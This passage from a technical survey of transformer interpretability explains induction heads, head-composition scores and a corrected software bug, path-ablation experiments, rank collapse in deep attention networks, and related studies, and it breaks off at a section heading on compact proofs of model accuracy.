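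A single layer cannot do this for arbitrary tokens. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the stream vectors at Y and at the second X initially have no information in common. A first-layer head's score for the pair depends only on the two tokens and their positions, and the vector at Y does not yet contain the information that X came before it. Two layers solve the problem as follows.

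1. A first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it. At Y, this previous-token head adds the vector $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_X$ to the stream, which now contains information about both Y and X.
2. A second-layer head, the induction head, computes its key at Y from this stream vector. The part of the key that matters comes from X, so the key is shifted by one position.
3. At the second X, the induction head computes its query from the embedding of X. The query for X matches the shifted key at Y, and the head attends to Y.
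4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies, so attending to Y raises the logit of Y.

The score in the third step comes from the term $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, with

$$W = W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

The pattern is the identity on the query side, because the present token supplies the query directly, and the previous-token head's pattern on the key side. The term therefore contributes $t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}$, which compares the present token with the token before the source. If $W$ has large positive entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, this contribution is large when the two tokens are the same. $W$ is then called a matching matrix, the counterpart of a copying matrix in the OV circuit.

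Suppose that a match adds 6 to the score and that the start token has a score of 3 from its own embedding. With no other contributions, the induction head's attention at the second X is as follows (all numbers are invented):

| Source | Token before it | Score from own embedding | Score from the match | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | none | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| X | Start token | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
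| Y | X | 0 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Z | Y | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| X (the destination) | Z | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

If the OV circuit raises every ordinary token's own logit by 5 and has only zeros in the column for the start token, the head adds about 4.7 to the logit of Y.

One position earlier, at Z, the head has no previous Z to match. The start token gets an attention weight of 0.87, and the head adds only about 0.2 to the logits of X, Y and Z. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their models, where an induction head without a match attends to the start token and does nothing. To make such resting positions visible, they plot value-weighted patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source position.

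All of the 4.7 comes from the path through the induction head alone. The previous-token head's weights do not appear in that path's OV circuit, so deleting that head while keeping the induction head's attention pattern frozen would not change this contribution to the logit of Y.

The one-layer copying heads of the previous section raise a token's logit wherever learned statistics make the token plausible. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the text, so it can confidently predict a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

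Taylor builds an induction head by hand, using an identity matrix for the matching and a matrix with ones just off the diagonal for the shift. He tests it by computing its attention on six random vectors repeated three times, and the resulting pattern looks like that of a real induction head. However, his code as printed compares each source with the token after the destination, which is unavailable to a causal model. The construction is sound, but this test would not have caught an error in the direction of the shift, because on a repeating sequence the wrong comparison gives almost the same pattern as the correct one.

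An induction head can use Q-composition instead of K-composition if the stream contains position vectors. A first-layer head attends from the second X to the first and copies that token's position. A second-layer head then uses the copied position in its query to attend to the token after the first X. This requires the first head to move a position vector through its OV circuit. The post *induction heads illustrated* points out that the head cannot do this in models that add position vectors only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, such as those of Elhage and colleagues. These models might still build such an induction head if they can work out positions in another way.

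### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which heads compose in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues measure the size of the matrix that connects them. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F} ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. For Q-composition, the transpose $W_{QK}^{h_2\top}$ takes the place of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for V-composition, $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. The score is zero if the later head ignores every direction to which the earlier head writes.

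In a stream of 768 dimensions, even two randomly oriented matrices have a score of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value they find for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs cannot reach the maximum score of 1, because that requires both matrices to have rank one and share their direction. If the later head reads exactly the 64 dimensions to which the earlier one writes, with equal strength in each, the score is only 0.125. The score therefore depends on both how much two heads overlap and how concentrated their weights are.

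Other work has looked for finer measures. The post *formalizing composition* describes composition as one matrix reading from the subspace to which another writes, but its first formal definition was too coarse for real models. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) takes the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It also measures how strong the diagonal of $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ is, which is a closer test for induction heads because a large product does not necessarily match a token with itself. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) extends the Frobenius score to other pairs of matrices, such as the two heads' QK matrices.

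In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the only significant composition in the original plot of these scores was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the present token and the one two places back. These second-layer heads were the induction heads. Most other heads had scores well below those of random matrices, so the rest of the model looked like a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

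### The correction

Part of this simplicity came from a software bug, which Chris Olah, one of the authors, later described in a comment on the paper. To save time, the team's software changed the order of the factors in long matrix products. This is allowed for eigenvalues, as in the shortcut for OV circuits in the previous section, but it is wrong for the Frobenius norm. A small example shows why:

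$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but the norm of $AB$ is 0 and that of $BA$ is 1.

For K-composition, the software should have computed the norm of $W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}$. In some cases it computed the norm of $W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$ instead, and in others it used a third ordering. In the first wrong ordering, $W_V^{h_1}$ is next to $W_Q^{h_2\top}$, so the norm is large only if the later head's query uses the same kind of information that the earlier head moves into its key, as happens with an induction head. The faulty measure therefore detected induction heads well and filtered out other kinds of composition.

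The bug affected only this plot. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Most notably, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

This extra head can make the matching more selective. In the text "red car fast, blue car slow, red car", a minimal induction head divides its attention between "fast" and "slow", because both follow "car". A term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$ compares the token before the destination with the token two places before the source, where $A^{-n}$ is a pattern that attends $n$ places back. These tokens are both "red" when the source is "fast", but they differ when it is "slow", which has "blue" two places before it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such terms are why some two-layer models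 develop heads that attend further back than one token.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that this idea works for a context of any fixed length $k$. One first-layer head averages the current token and the $k-1$ tokens before it, and another averages the $k$ tokens before the current one. The weights in each average are powers of 3, so the result depends on the tokens' order as well as their identity. A second-layer head compares the first average at the destination with the second average at each source. If the scores are large enough, this head attends only to tokens that followed the same $k$ tokens earlier in the text. The construction also uses MLP layers and layer normalisation, and it proves only that suitable weights exist.

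### Tests on random text and on the signs of the weights

The composition scores show that two heads are connected but not what the connection does. Elhage and colleagues tested the induction hypothesis on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current token in the earlier copies. They could not have relied on familiar word combinations, because the tokens were in random order. The test does not show how the heads find the right position, because an induction head built by Q-composition would also pass it.

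A second test of the mechanism uses eigenvalues. If the account above is right, the matching matrix $W$ and the OV circuit should both map tokens to themselves, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a plot of all heads by the share of positive eigenvalues in each circuit, the induction heads all had very high shares in both.

The team picked these heads partly for their large K-composition, but this does not make the test circular because, as they point out, a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues. This is also true for the faulty measure, since multiplying the matching matrix by −1 would make all the positive eigenvalues negative but leave either norm unchanged. The test's weakness is that the eigenvalue summary detects copying or matching only on average.

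### Induction circuits in training

A mechanism made of two heads is useless until both exist, which raises the question of how training produces it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks composition scores through the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

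| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned bigram statistics |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences, and the heads of the later induction circuit began to compose |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and predictions late in a text improved relative to early ones |

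So the connection between the heads began to form before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed signs of induction. Later, the induction heads' K-composition with other first-layer heads fell. By the end of the last stage in the table, the model had become better at completing the name "Dursley" when it had already appeared in the text. The tokenizer splits this name into "D", "urs" and "ley".

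The order of events may depend on the task. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains a two-layer model with nine heads per layer on an artificial matching task. In this model, previous-token heads and induction heads appeared together at about step 200, just as the loss dropped. In both studies, the previous-token heads are in the first layer and the induction heads are in the second.

### Recovering the circuit without looking for it

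All these tests start from a hypothesis about induction heads. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, instead used a general method that writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Small additional networks learn which of these rank-one matrices the model needs at each position of an input. The training favours using as few of them as possible while still reproducing the model's output.

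They applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer. Each input was a sequence of random tokens in which a special token $s$ appeared twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model had to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$. The table gives the average number of pieces that the method found necessary at each relevant position:

| Matrix | At the first $s$ | At $m$ | At the last $s$ | Different pieces in total |
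|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer, key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer, value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer, query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer, key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer, value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 11 |

The first three rows describe the previous-token step, in which $m$ attends to the first $s$ and receives information from it. The last three rows describe the induction step, in which the last $s$ attends to $m$. Christensen and Smith suggest that the last matrix needs more pieces because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens.

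The first head finds the previous token through its key matrix, which aligns the token at position $n$ with the position vector for $n+1$. Removing the position vector from the query at $m$ reduced the attention from $m$ to the first $s$ from 1.0 to 0.09.

The reduced model reproduced the original's output and second-layer attention pattern almost perfectly, but not its first-layer pattern. Only the prediction at the last position counted, and the first-layer differences probably occur where they don't affect that prediction. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from removing parts of the model and that the true mechanism is hard to establish even for a toy model.

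The task is also easier than induction in real text. The model only has to match one special token, which explains why one piece was enough for the second layer's queries and one for its keys. An induction head that works on any repeated token needs a matching matrix of much higher rank. The experiment therefore supports the shifted key but gives little evidence about how a model matches tokens in general.

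### Are attention patterns explanations?

Attention patterns are easy to plot, and many researchers once read them as explanations of a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the criticism that followed. Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention patterns that led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. Removing tokens with high attention often had little effect on the prediction, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes changed it a great deal.

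Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reaches its output. An attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for generating hypotheses, but that only interventions on the model can confirm them.

Elhage and colleagues argue that in attention-only models, a head's attention pattern is a fair guide to its effect on the logits when the head acts alone, because its contribution is a sum over source tokens, weighted by attention. The pattern can mislead when heads compose.

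Even for a head acting alone, one has to read the attention pattern together with the OV circuit. In the induction example, the start token gets a weight of 0.87 at Z but contributes nothing. Different patterns can also give the same prediction, as Jain and Wallace observed. In the earlier example with two copies of "A", for instance, shifting attention between them changed nothing.

The induction head illustrates both sides of the argument. Its attention pattern correctly shows that the prediction of Y comes from the earlier Y. But the pattern understates the importance of the first X, which gets a weight of only 0.002 and is as necessary to the prediction as Y is. If we replace the first X with another token, V, so that the text is "V Y Z X", the match disappears, the weight on Y falls from 0.95 to 0.04, and the head's contribution to the logit of Y falls from 4.7 to 0.2. The first X affects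 the prediction through the key at Y, not through the induction head's attention to X.

The previous-token head's pattern is also misleading. The head attends from Y to X, but its main effect appears two positions later, at the second X, where the induction head uses what the previous-token head wrote at Y. A reader looking at the pattern might think the head helps predict the token after Y.

With V-composition, a second-layer head that attends to "makes" may be moving information that a first-layer head copied there from "grandma". This path is visible only in the product of the two heads' attention patterns.

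## Removing paths: how much the longer ones contribute

A model with two layers of 12 heads has 169 paths, and one with twelve such layers has about 23 trillion, so the expansion is useful only if most paths contribute little. The composition scores in the previous section can't show whether they do, even for two layers, because each of the 144 virtual heads might be negligible by itself while all of them together noticeably improve the predictions. A more direct method is ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring how much worse it predicts.

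### Removing all paths above a given order

To ablate an ordinary head, a program sets the head's output to zero. A virtual head has no output of its own, because the model computes its contribution only as part of what a second-layer head adds to the stream. Running the expanded formula with some terms left out would work, but the cost would grow exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues instead run the ordinary model several times:

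1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run to the stream. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets paths pass through one more head.

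For two layers, let $B_1 = \sum_{h \in H_1} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$ be the combined action of the first-layer heads with their attention patterns frozen, and let $B_2$ be the same sum over the second layer. In the second run, the heads of both layers read only the embeddings $x^0$, because the stream contains nothing else. Their saved outputs sum to $B_1 x^0$ for the first layer and $B_2 x^0$ for the second, and the third run adds these to the stream. The second-layer heads then read $x^0 + B_1 x^0$, but their new outputs reach the stream only in the fourth run.

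| Run | Second-layer heads read | Stream at the end | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $x^0$ | $x^0$ | Direct path |
| 3 | $x^0 + B_1 x^0$ | $x^0 + B_1 x^0 + B_2 x^0$ | Up to one head |
| 4 | $x^0 + B_1 x^0$ | $x^0 + B_1 x^0 + B_2 x^0 + B_2 B_1 x^0$ | All |

The drop in loss from the second run to the third is the marginal effect of the single-head paths, and the drop from the third to the fourth is the marginal effect of the virtual heads. The last run is unnecessary because it gives the same logits as the first. Without it, a twelve-layer model needs 13 runs to separate the paths of every order.

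In the earlier three-token example, the logits were $(0, 0, 1)$ from the direct path alone, $(2, 0.25, 1.5)$ with the single-head paths added, and $(2, 3.75, 1.5)$ with the virtual head added as well. If B is the correct next token, the losses are 1.55, 2.33 and 0.25. In this invented model, the single-head paths raise the loss by 0.78, and the virtual head lowers it by 2.08.

In the trained two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that all the virtual heads together had only a small marginal effect on the loss. When they divided the single-head paths by layer, the second-layer heads mattered more. For such models, they advise studying the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. The ablation measures the loss directly, so these results don't depend on the composition scores that the software bug distorted.

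Layers can depend on each other even when virtual heads have a small effect, because the saved attention patterns still include the effects of Q- and K-composition. An induction head, for instance, counts as a path of order one. Elhage and colleagues stress that their result concerns only V-composition, and add that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

### Why long paths can lose information

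Dong and colleagues studied the question theoretically, in a network of attention layers without skip connections, where every path goes through a head in every layer. They proved that the vectors at all positions become more alike with each layer, until the matrix of stream vectors has identical rows, and therefore rank one, and the vectors no longer distinguish one position from another.

The argument separates what the positions share from what distinguishes them. With one row per token, write the stream vectors as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $x$ is a common vector and the remainder $R$ is as small as possible. Apart from biases and the usual constant, the attention scores are

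$$X W_{QK} X^\top = \mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}\, x\mathbf{1}^\top + R\, W_{QK}\, x\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK} R^\top + R\, W_{QK} R^\top .$$

The first two terms add the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels them. The third term is the same for every destination. Only the last term makes the attention pattern vary by destination, and it is quadratic in $R$.

If that term were zero, every position would receive the same weighted average, and the collapse would be complete after one layer. When it is small, the outputs differ only because slightly different patterns average slightly different vectors. The difference in patterns is of order $R^2$ and the difference in vectors is of order $R$, so the new remainder is of order $R^3$. For $H$ heads per layer, the bound for one layer is

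$$\lVert R_{\text{out}} \rVert \le c\, \lVert R \rVert^3, \qquad c = \frac{4 \beta H}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} ,$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights, and the size of $R$ is the geometric mean of two matrix norms. Applying the bound $L$ times gives the theorem:

$$\lVert R_L \rVert \le c^{(3^L - 1)/2}\, \lVert R_0 \rVert^{3^L} .$$

Dong and colleagues call this doubly exponential convergence because the exponent $3^L$ grows exponentially with depth. With $c = 1$ and an initial remainder of 0.5, the upper limits on the remainder after one, two and three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. Halving the remainder in each layer would leave 0.06 after three. The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth, but the remainder in each path shrinks so much faster that the remainder of their sum shrinks too.

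The bound shrinks only if $c \lVert R \rVert^2 < 1$. Otherwise it grows from layer to layer and is uninformative. Dong and colleagues state the condition as $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ for inputs with a small remainder. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions, $\beta$ would have to be below 1/6. They consider this condition too pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range in their experiments.

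The proof also assumes that every position can attend to every other, which is not true of the causal models that Elhage and colleagues studied. With a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, while the second attends to itself and the first, so their patterns differ even if $R W_{QK} R^\top$ is zero. For two positions with equal scores, a layer halves the difference between the averaged vectors instead of cubing it. Long paths can still blur positions in such a model, but not necessarily at the cubic rate. A path through ten previous-token heads doesn't blur them at all, because it attends ten tokens back without averaging any positions together.

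Dong and colleagues tested the collapse on three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, with 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the vectors rapidly became alike in all three. The MLP layers did not seem to slow the collapse, although in theory they can. The researchers caution that removing the skip connections also gave the MLP layers inputs unlike any in training.

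In a smaller experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then repeatedly fed its own output. Without MLPs and skip connections, the two points gradually merged. This was hardly visible when the width was 128 instead of 32, which fits the theory, since wider models start with a larger $\beta$.

With skip connections, paths can bypass layers, and the path that bypasses all of them leaves $R$ unchanged. Dong and colleagues show that for any depth there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the remainder doesn't shrink. Their simplest example sets all value weights to zero, so that the attention layers do nothing, but we can infer little about trained networks from it. They also derive an upper bound for networks with skip connections, but it is too large to be informative, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.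 They hypothesize that short paths prevent the collapse, and they tested this by experiment.

### Predictions from paths of a single length

Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models on three tasks that each require a label at every position. Then, without further training, they computed the outputs of randomly chosen paths of the same length and made predictions from the normalised sum of these outputs alone.

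| Task | Training data | Heads per layer, width | Accuracy, paths through one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise random binary labels | 500 sentences of 128 tokens | 2, 250 | above 0.8 |
| Put letters in alphabetical order | 1,000 sequences of 8 letters | 2, 48 | above 0.6 |
| Find the points on the convex hull | 10,000 sets of 10 points | 3, 84 | above 0.65 |

In all three tasks, accuracy fell as the paths became longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell less for the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points), where the baseline is to give every point the more common label. The direct path was useless, probably because a letter or a point by itself doesn't reveal its place among the others. The direct path does better in language because the current token alone gives bigram statistics.

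Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that long paths predict poorly on their own. A path could be useless by itself and still correct the errors of other paths. Normalising the sum also discards its size, so the test doesn't measure how much the long paths add to the full model's output. Elhage and colleagues' algorithm avoids both problems because it adds the longer paths to the shorter ones at their actual size.

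### Path length in image networks

The idea of testing paths by length comes from image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studies networks made of blocks that each compute $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. A signal can go through or around each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths.

Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained network with 54 blocks. This made almost no difference to the error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, unless the block was one of the few that reduce the resolution. Deleting any layer from a comparison network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. When they deleted more blocks from the first network or shuffled the order of its blocks, the error rose gradually. They compare this to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined,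 where losing a few members does limited harm.

With ten blocks gone, the error was still around 20%, which they describe as a slight drop in performance, although the full network's error was about 6%. The deletion leaves $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. (Veit and colleagues give one in a million, apparently by mistake.)

Deleting blocks removes paths of all lengths, but it removes a larger share of the long ones because they are more likely to contain a deleted block. Deleting ten blocks leaves 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27. Block deletion is therefore only a rough test of the effect of path length.

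A second experiment measured how much paths of each length contribute to training. Veit and colleagues sampled individual paths and recorded the size of the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights, after it had travelled back along each path. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

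These results concern a different kind of path. The blocks are non-linear, so $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ does not split into one part for $y_0$ and another for $f_1(y_0)$, and the output is not a sum with one term per path. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived what takes the place of such a sum. If each block adds $\lambda F_i$ to the stream, then $n$ blocks turn an input $z$ into

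$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\, F_i(z) + \dots$$

The second-order terms contain the derivative $F_j'$ instead of $F_j$, and later terms involve higher derivatives. If all the $F_i$ are linear, $F_j'$ is $F_j$ itself, and the series ends after order $n$. The series is then the path expansion of an attention-only model with frozen patterns, where all heads of a layer are grouped together.

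Dherin and Munn also note that the comparison with an ensemble is inexact because the paths share weights. Their formula helps to explain when long paths can matter. With linear blocks, order $k$ has exactly $\binom{n}{k}$ terms, each with a factor of $\lambda^k$. Non-linear blocks add further terms from the third order on. If the blocks are linear and every product of them is otherwise no larger than the input, the total for each order in a twelve-layer network is at most the following multiple of the input:

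| Scale of each layer's contribution | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 12 | 66 | 220 | 495 |
| $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{12}$ | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| $\lambda = 1/12$ | 1 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The terms can partly cancel, so the real totals may be much smaller. Still, the table shows that the importance of the longer paths depends strongly on the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream. At 1/12, the short paths dominate even though there are few of them. Dherin and Munn found that networks scaled by $1/n$ trained stably without normalisation layers, but that scaling closer to $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better test accuracy. At that scale, the second- and third-order terms could outweigh the first-order terms.

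### Paths that help only in combination

A path can perform at chance level by itself and still improve the network's predictions. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) gives a constructed example while developing a theory of how networks learn to combine paths. In the paper's network, every head computes its attention pattern from the raw input, even in later layers. This excludes Q- and K-composition, so heads interact only through their values. The network also has no skip connections, so each of its $H^L$ paths passes through a head in every layer.

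The theory treats the attention patterns as given and describes what the network learns on the value side. It predicts the label of a new input from the training examples, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For inputs $\mu$ and $\nu$, the kernel is a weighted sum over pairs of paths:

$$K^{\mu\nu} = \frac{1}{H^L} \sum_{\pi, \pi'} U^{\pi\pi'}\, C^{\mu\nu}_{\pi\pi'} .$$

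$C^{\mu\nu}_{\pi\pi'}$ compares input $\mu$, averaged with the attention patterns along path $\pi$, with input $\nu$, averaged along path $\pi'$. The weight $U^{\pi\pi'}$ is the overlap between what the network has learned on the two paths. In an infinitely wide network with comparatively few training examples, this weight is the same for every path paired with itself and zero for any two different paths. When the number of examples is comparable to the width, training adjusts the weights to the task.

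Tiberi and colleagues illustrated this with a network of two layers and two heads per layer. Its task was to classify noisy sequences that switched between two hidden states by whether the probability of a switch at each step was 0.3 or 0.7. They set the attention weights of one head in each layer by hand and those of the other heads at random. The path through the two hand-set heads classified about 94% of the sequences correctly. The other three paths, when tested alone, were at chance level, about 50%.

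The three had different effects, however, when combined with the good path. Two made the predictions worse, while the third improved them, especially on noisier data, because the network could use it to cancel noise in the good path. A network of width 10 learned to suppress the two harmful paths and to give the good path and the helpful one opposing weights. With a width of 1,000 and the same 100 training examples, the network behaved almost like the infinitely wide one, failed to suppress the harmful paths, and did worse than the good path alone. Testing paths in isolation, as Dong and colleagues did, would have made the helpful path look as worthless as the harmful ones.

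The theory can also identify heads that a network could do without. Tiberi and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train a model with two layers of four heads to match a third image to one of two labelled images of handwritten characters. They scored each head by summing the absolute values of $U^{\pi\pi'}$ for all pairs of paths through it. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads without retraining cut the parameters by 25% and lowered accuracy only marginally. Accuracy improved on images of clothing, which were not in the training data.

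Removing two heads left eight of the 16 paths if the heads were in the same layer and nine if they were in different layers. In a larger model with eight heads per layer, 25% of the heads could also be removed. These results suggest that some paths are dispensable, but they are not evidence that long paths in particular are, because all paths in these models have the same length.

### A two-layer model that needs its virtual head

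Indirect object identification is the task of naming the person who receives something. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Adhikari trained small models on a simplified version of this task, and they solve it in two ways. One uses only single-head paths, and the other depends on a path through two heads.

The first is the one-layer, two-head model described earlier, in which one head adds up the two names and the other adds a contrast between them. From the last position, the first head attends to the two fixed positions of the opening names, regardless of which names are there. The second attends to the repeated name and the name that occurs only once. The eigenvalues of the OV circuits fit these roles. The first head copies. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive and the other half have negative real parts,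 so it raises some combinations of names and lowers others. A model trained without position vectors still reached about 70% accuracy.

The second model has two layers with one head each. In the trained model, the first head moves information from the first two names to the position of the third. The second head then attends from the last position mainly to the third name and reads what the first head wrote there. The model could instead have solved the task as the first model does, with each head writing to its own four dimensions of the stream and working independently of the other.

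To find out which connections the model uses, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from one input of the second head at a time:

| Input of the second head | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

The paper's abstract attributes the model's composition mainly to queries and keys. These numbers are evidence that it comes mainly from queries and values, which is also the conclusion in the body of the paper.

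Ablating the values is the same operation as the third run in Elhage and colleagues' algorithm for two layers. The second head keeps its attention pattern but computes its values from the original embeddings alone, so the direct path and both single-head paths remain and the virtual head disappears. This removes almost all of the model's accuracy here, whereas it had a small effect in their language model.

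The drops in accuracy show that the model depends on these connections, but their size does not measure how much each connection contributes. Guessing between the two names in the input would be right half the time, so an accuracy near zero means that the altered model systematically gives wrong answers. Removing the first head's output takes away information, but it also gives the second head an input it never received in training.

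### Short paths, small models and large ones

Evidence from several small models consistently favors short paths, but the studies measured different things. Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads improve a language model's loss once the shorter paths are present. Dong and colleagues measured what paths of each length can predict alone. Most of Veit and colleagues' evidence on length concerns training, and the network they retrained still had all its long paths afterward.

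Adhikari's two-layer model is a clear exception. One difference is the number of heads. In a layer with 12 heads, many tasks can each have their own head, while a model with one head per layer has only two single-head paths. The measure also differs. A language model's loss averages over many kinds of predictions, so a virtual head that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand improves the average by only 0.002. On an artificial task, every example may require the same path.

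Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have far more of them. Dong and colleagues report that accuracy declined with path length in all the model sizes they tried, but their main models had six layers and solved artificial tasks. A direct test would be to apply the algorithm of Elhage and colleagues to deeper attention-only language models. This would take little compute, only about one run per layer, but no such measurement seems to have been published.

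### Redundancy and the choice of replacement

Ablation can underestimate how much a path contributes when another path duplicates its effect. Suppose the correct token has only one competitor, both logits start at 0, and a single-head path and a virtual head each add 5 to the correct token's logit. The loss is 0.693 without either path, 0.007 with one of them, and 0.00005 with both. Removing either path alone therefore barely raises the loss, although removing both makes the two tokens equally likely.

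The same example shows that ablation by order is biased toward shorter paths. The algorithm adds the single-head path first and attributes an improvement of 0.686 to it, which leaves only 0.007 for the virtual head. Adding them in the opposite order would attribute most of the improvement to the virtual head. The logits are a sum over paths, but the loss is not, so there is no unique way to divide the improvement among the paths. Elhage and colleagues' result means that the virtual heads in their model add little once the shorter paths are included, though they may still carry useful information that the shorter paths also carry.

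Another difficulty is that a component's apparent importance depends partly on what replaces it when it is removed. Suppose a group of long paths adds nearly the same vector to the stream in every text. Setting that vector to zero would raise the loss, even though the paths carry no information about the particular text and a fixed vector could replace them. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a different form of ablation and reports that it identifies the components involved in recalling facts better than earlier methods do.

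Ablating a trained model also doesn't show what the model could have learned without the removed part. Adhikari's trained two-layer model needs its virtual head, even though the one-layer model solves the same task without any. To find out whether language models need virtual heads, one would have to train a model in which later heads cannot read earlier heads' outputs into their values, much as Veit and colleagues retrained their network with fewer active blocks.

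Even a perfect ablation would only locate the important paths. We would still have to examine their matrices to learn what they compute. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023), which tests and refines hypotheses about induction heads in an attention-only transformer, defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, without considering what those parts compute. It describes the parts as sets of paths, so it can single out a connection between two heads as well as a whole head or layer.

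## Proving accuracy bounds from the paths

Ablation measures a model on a sample of inputs, so it cannot rule out failures on the others. A proof can, but the simplest way to prove that a model is accurate is to run it on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove its accuracy with far less computation than checking every input, and they used this to test explanations. They applied the test to small attention-only models, starting from the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues.

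### Models that find the largest number

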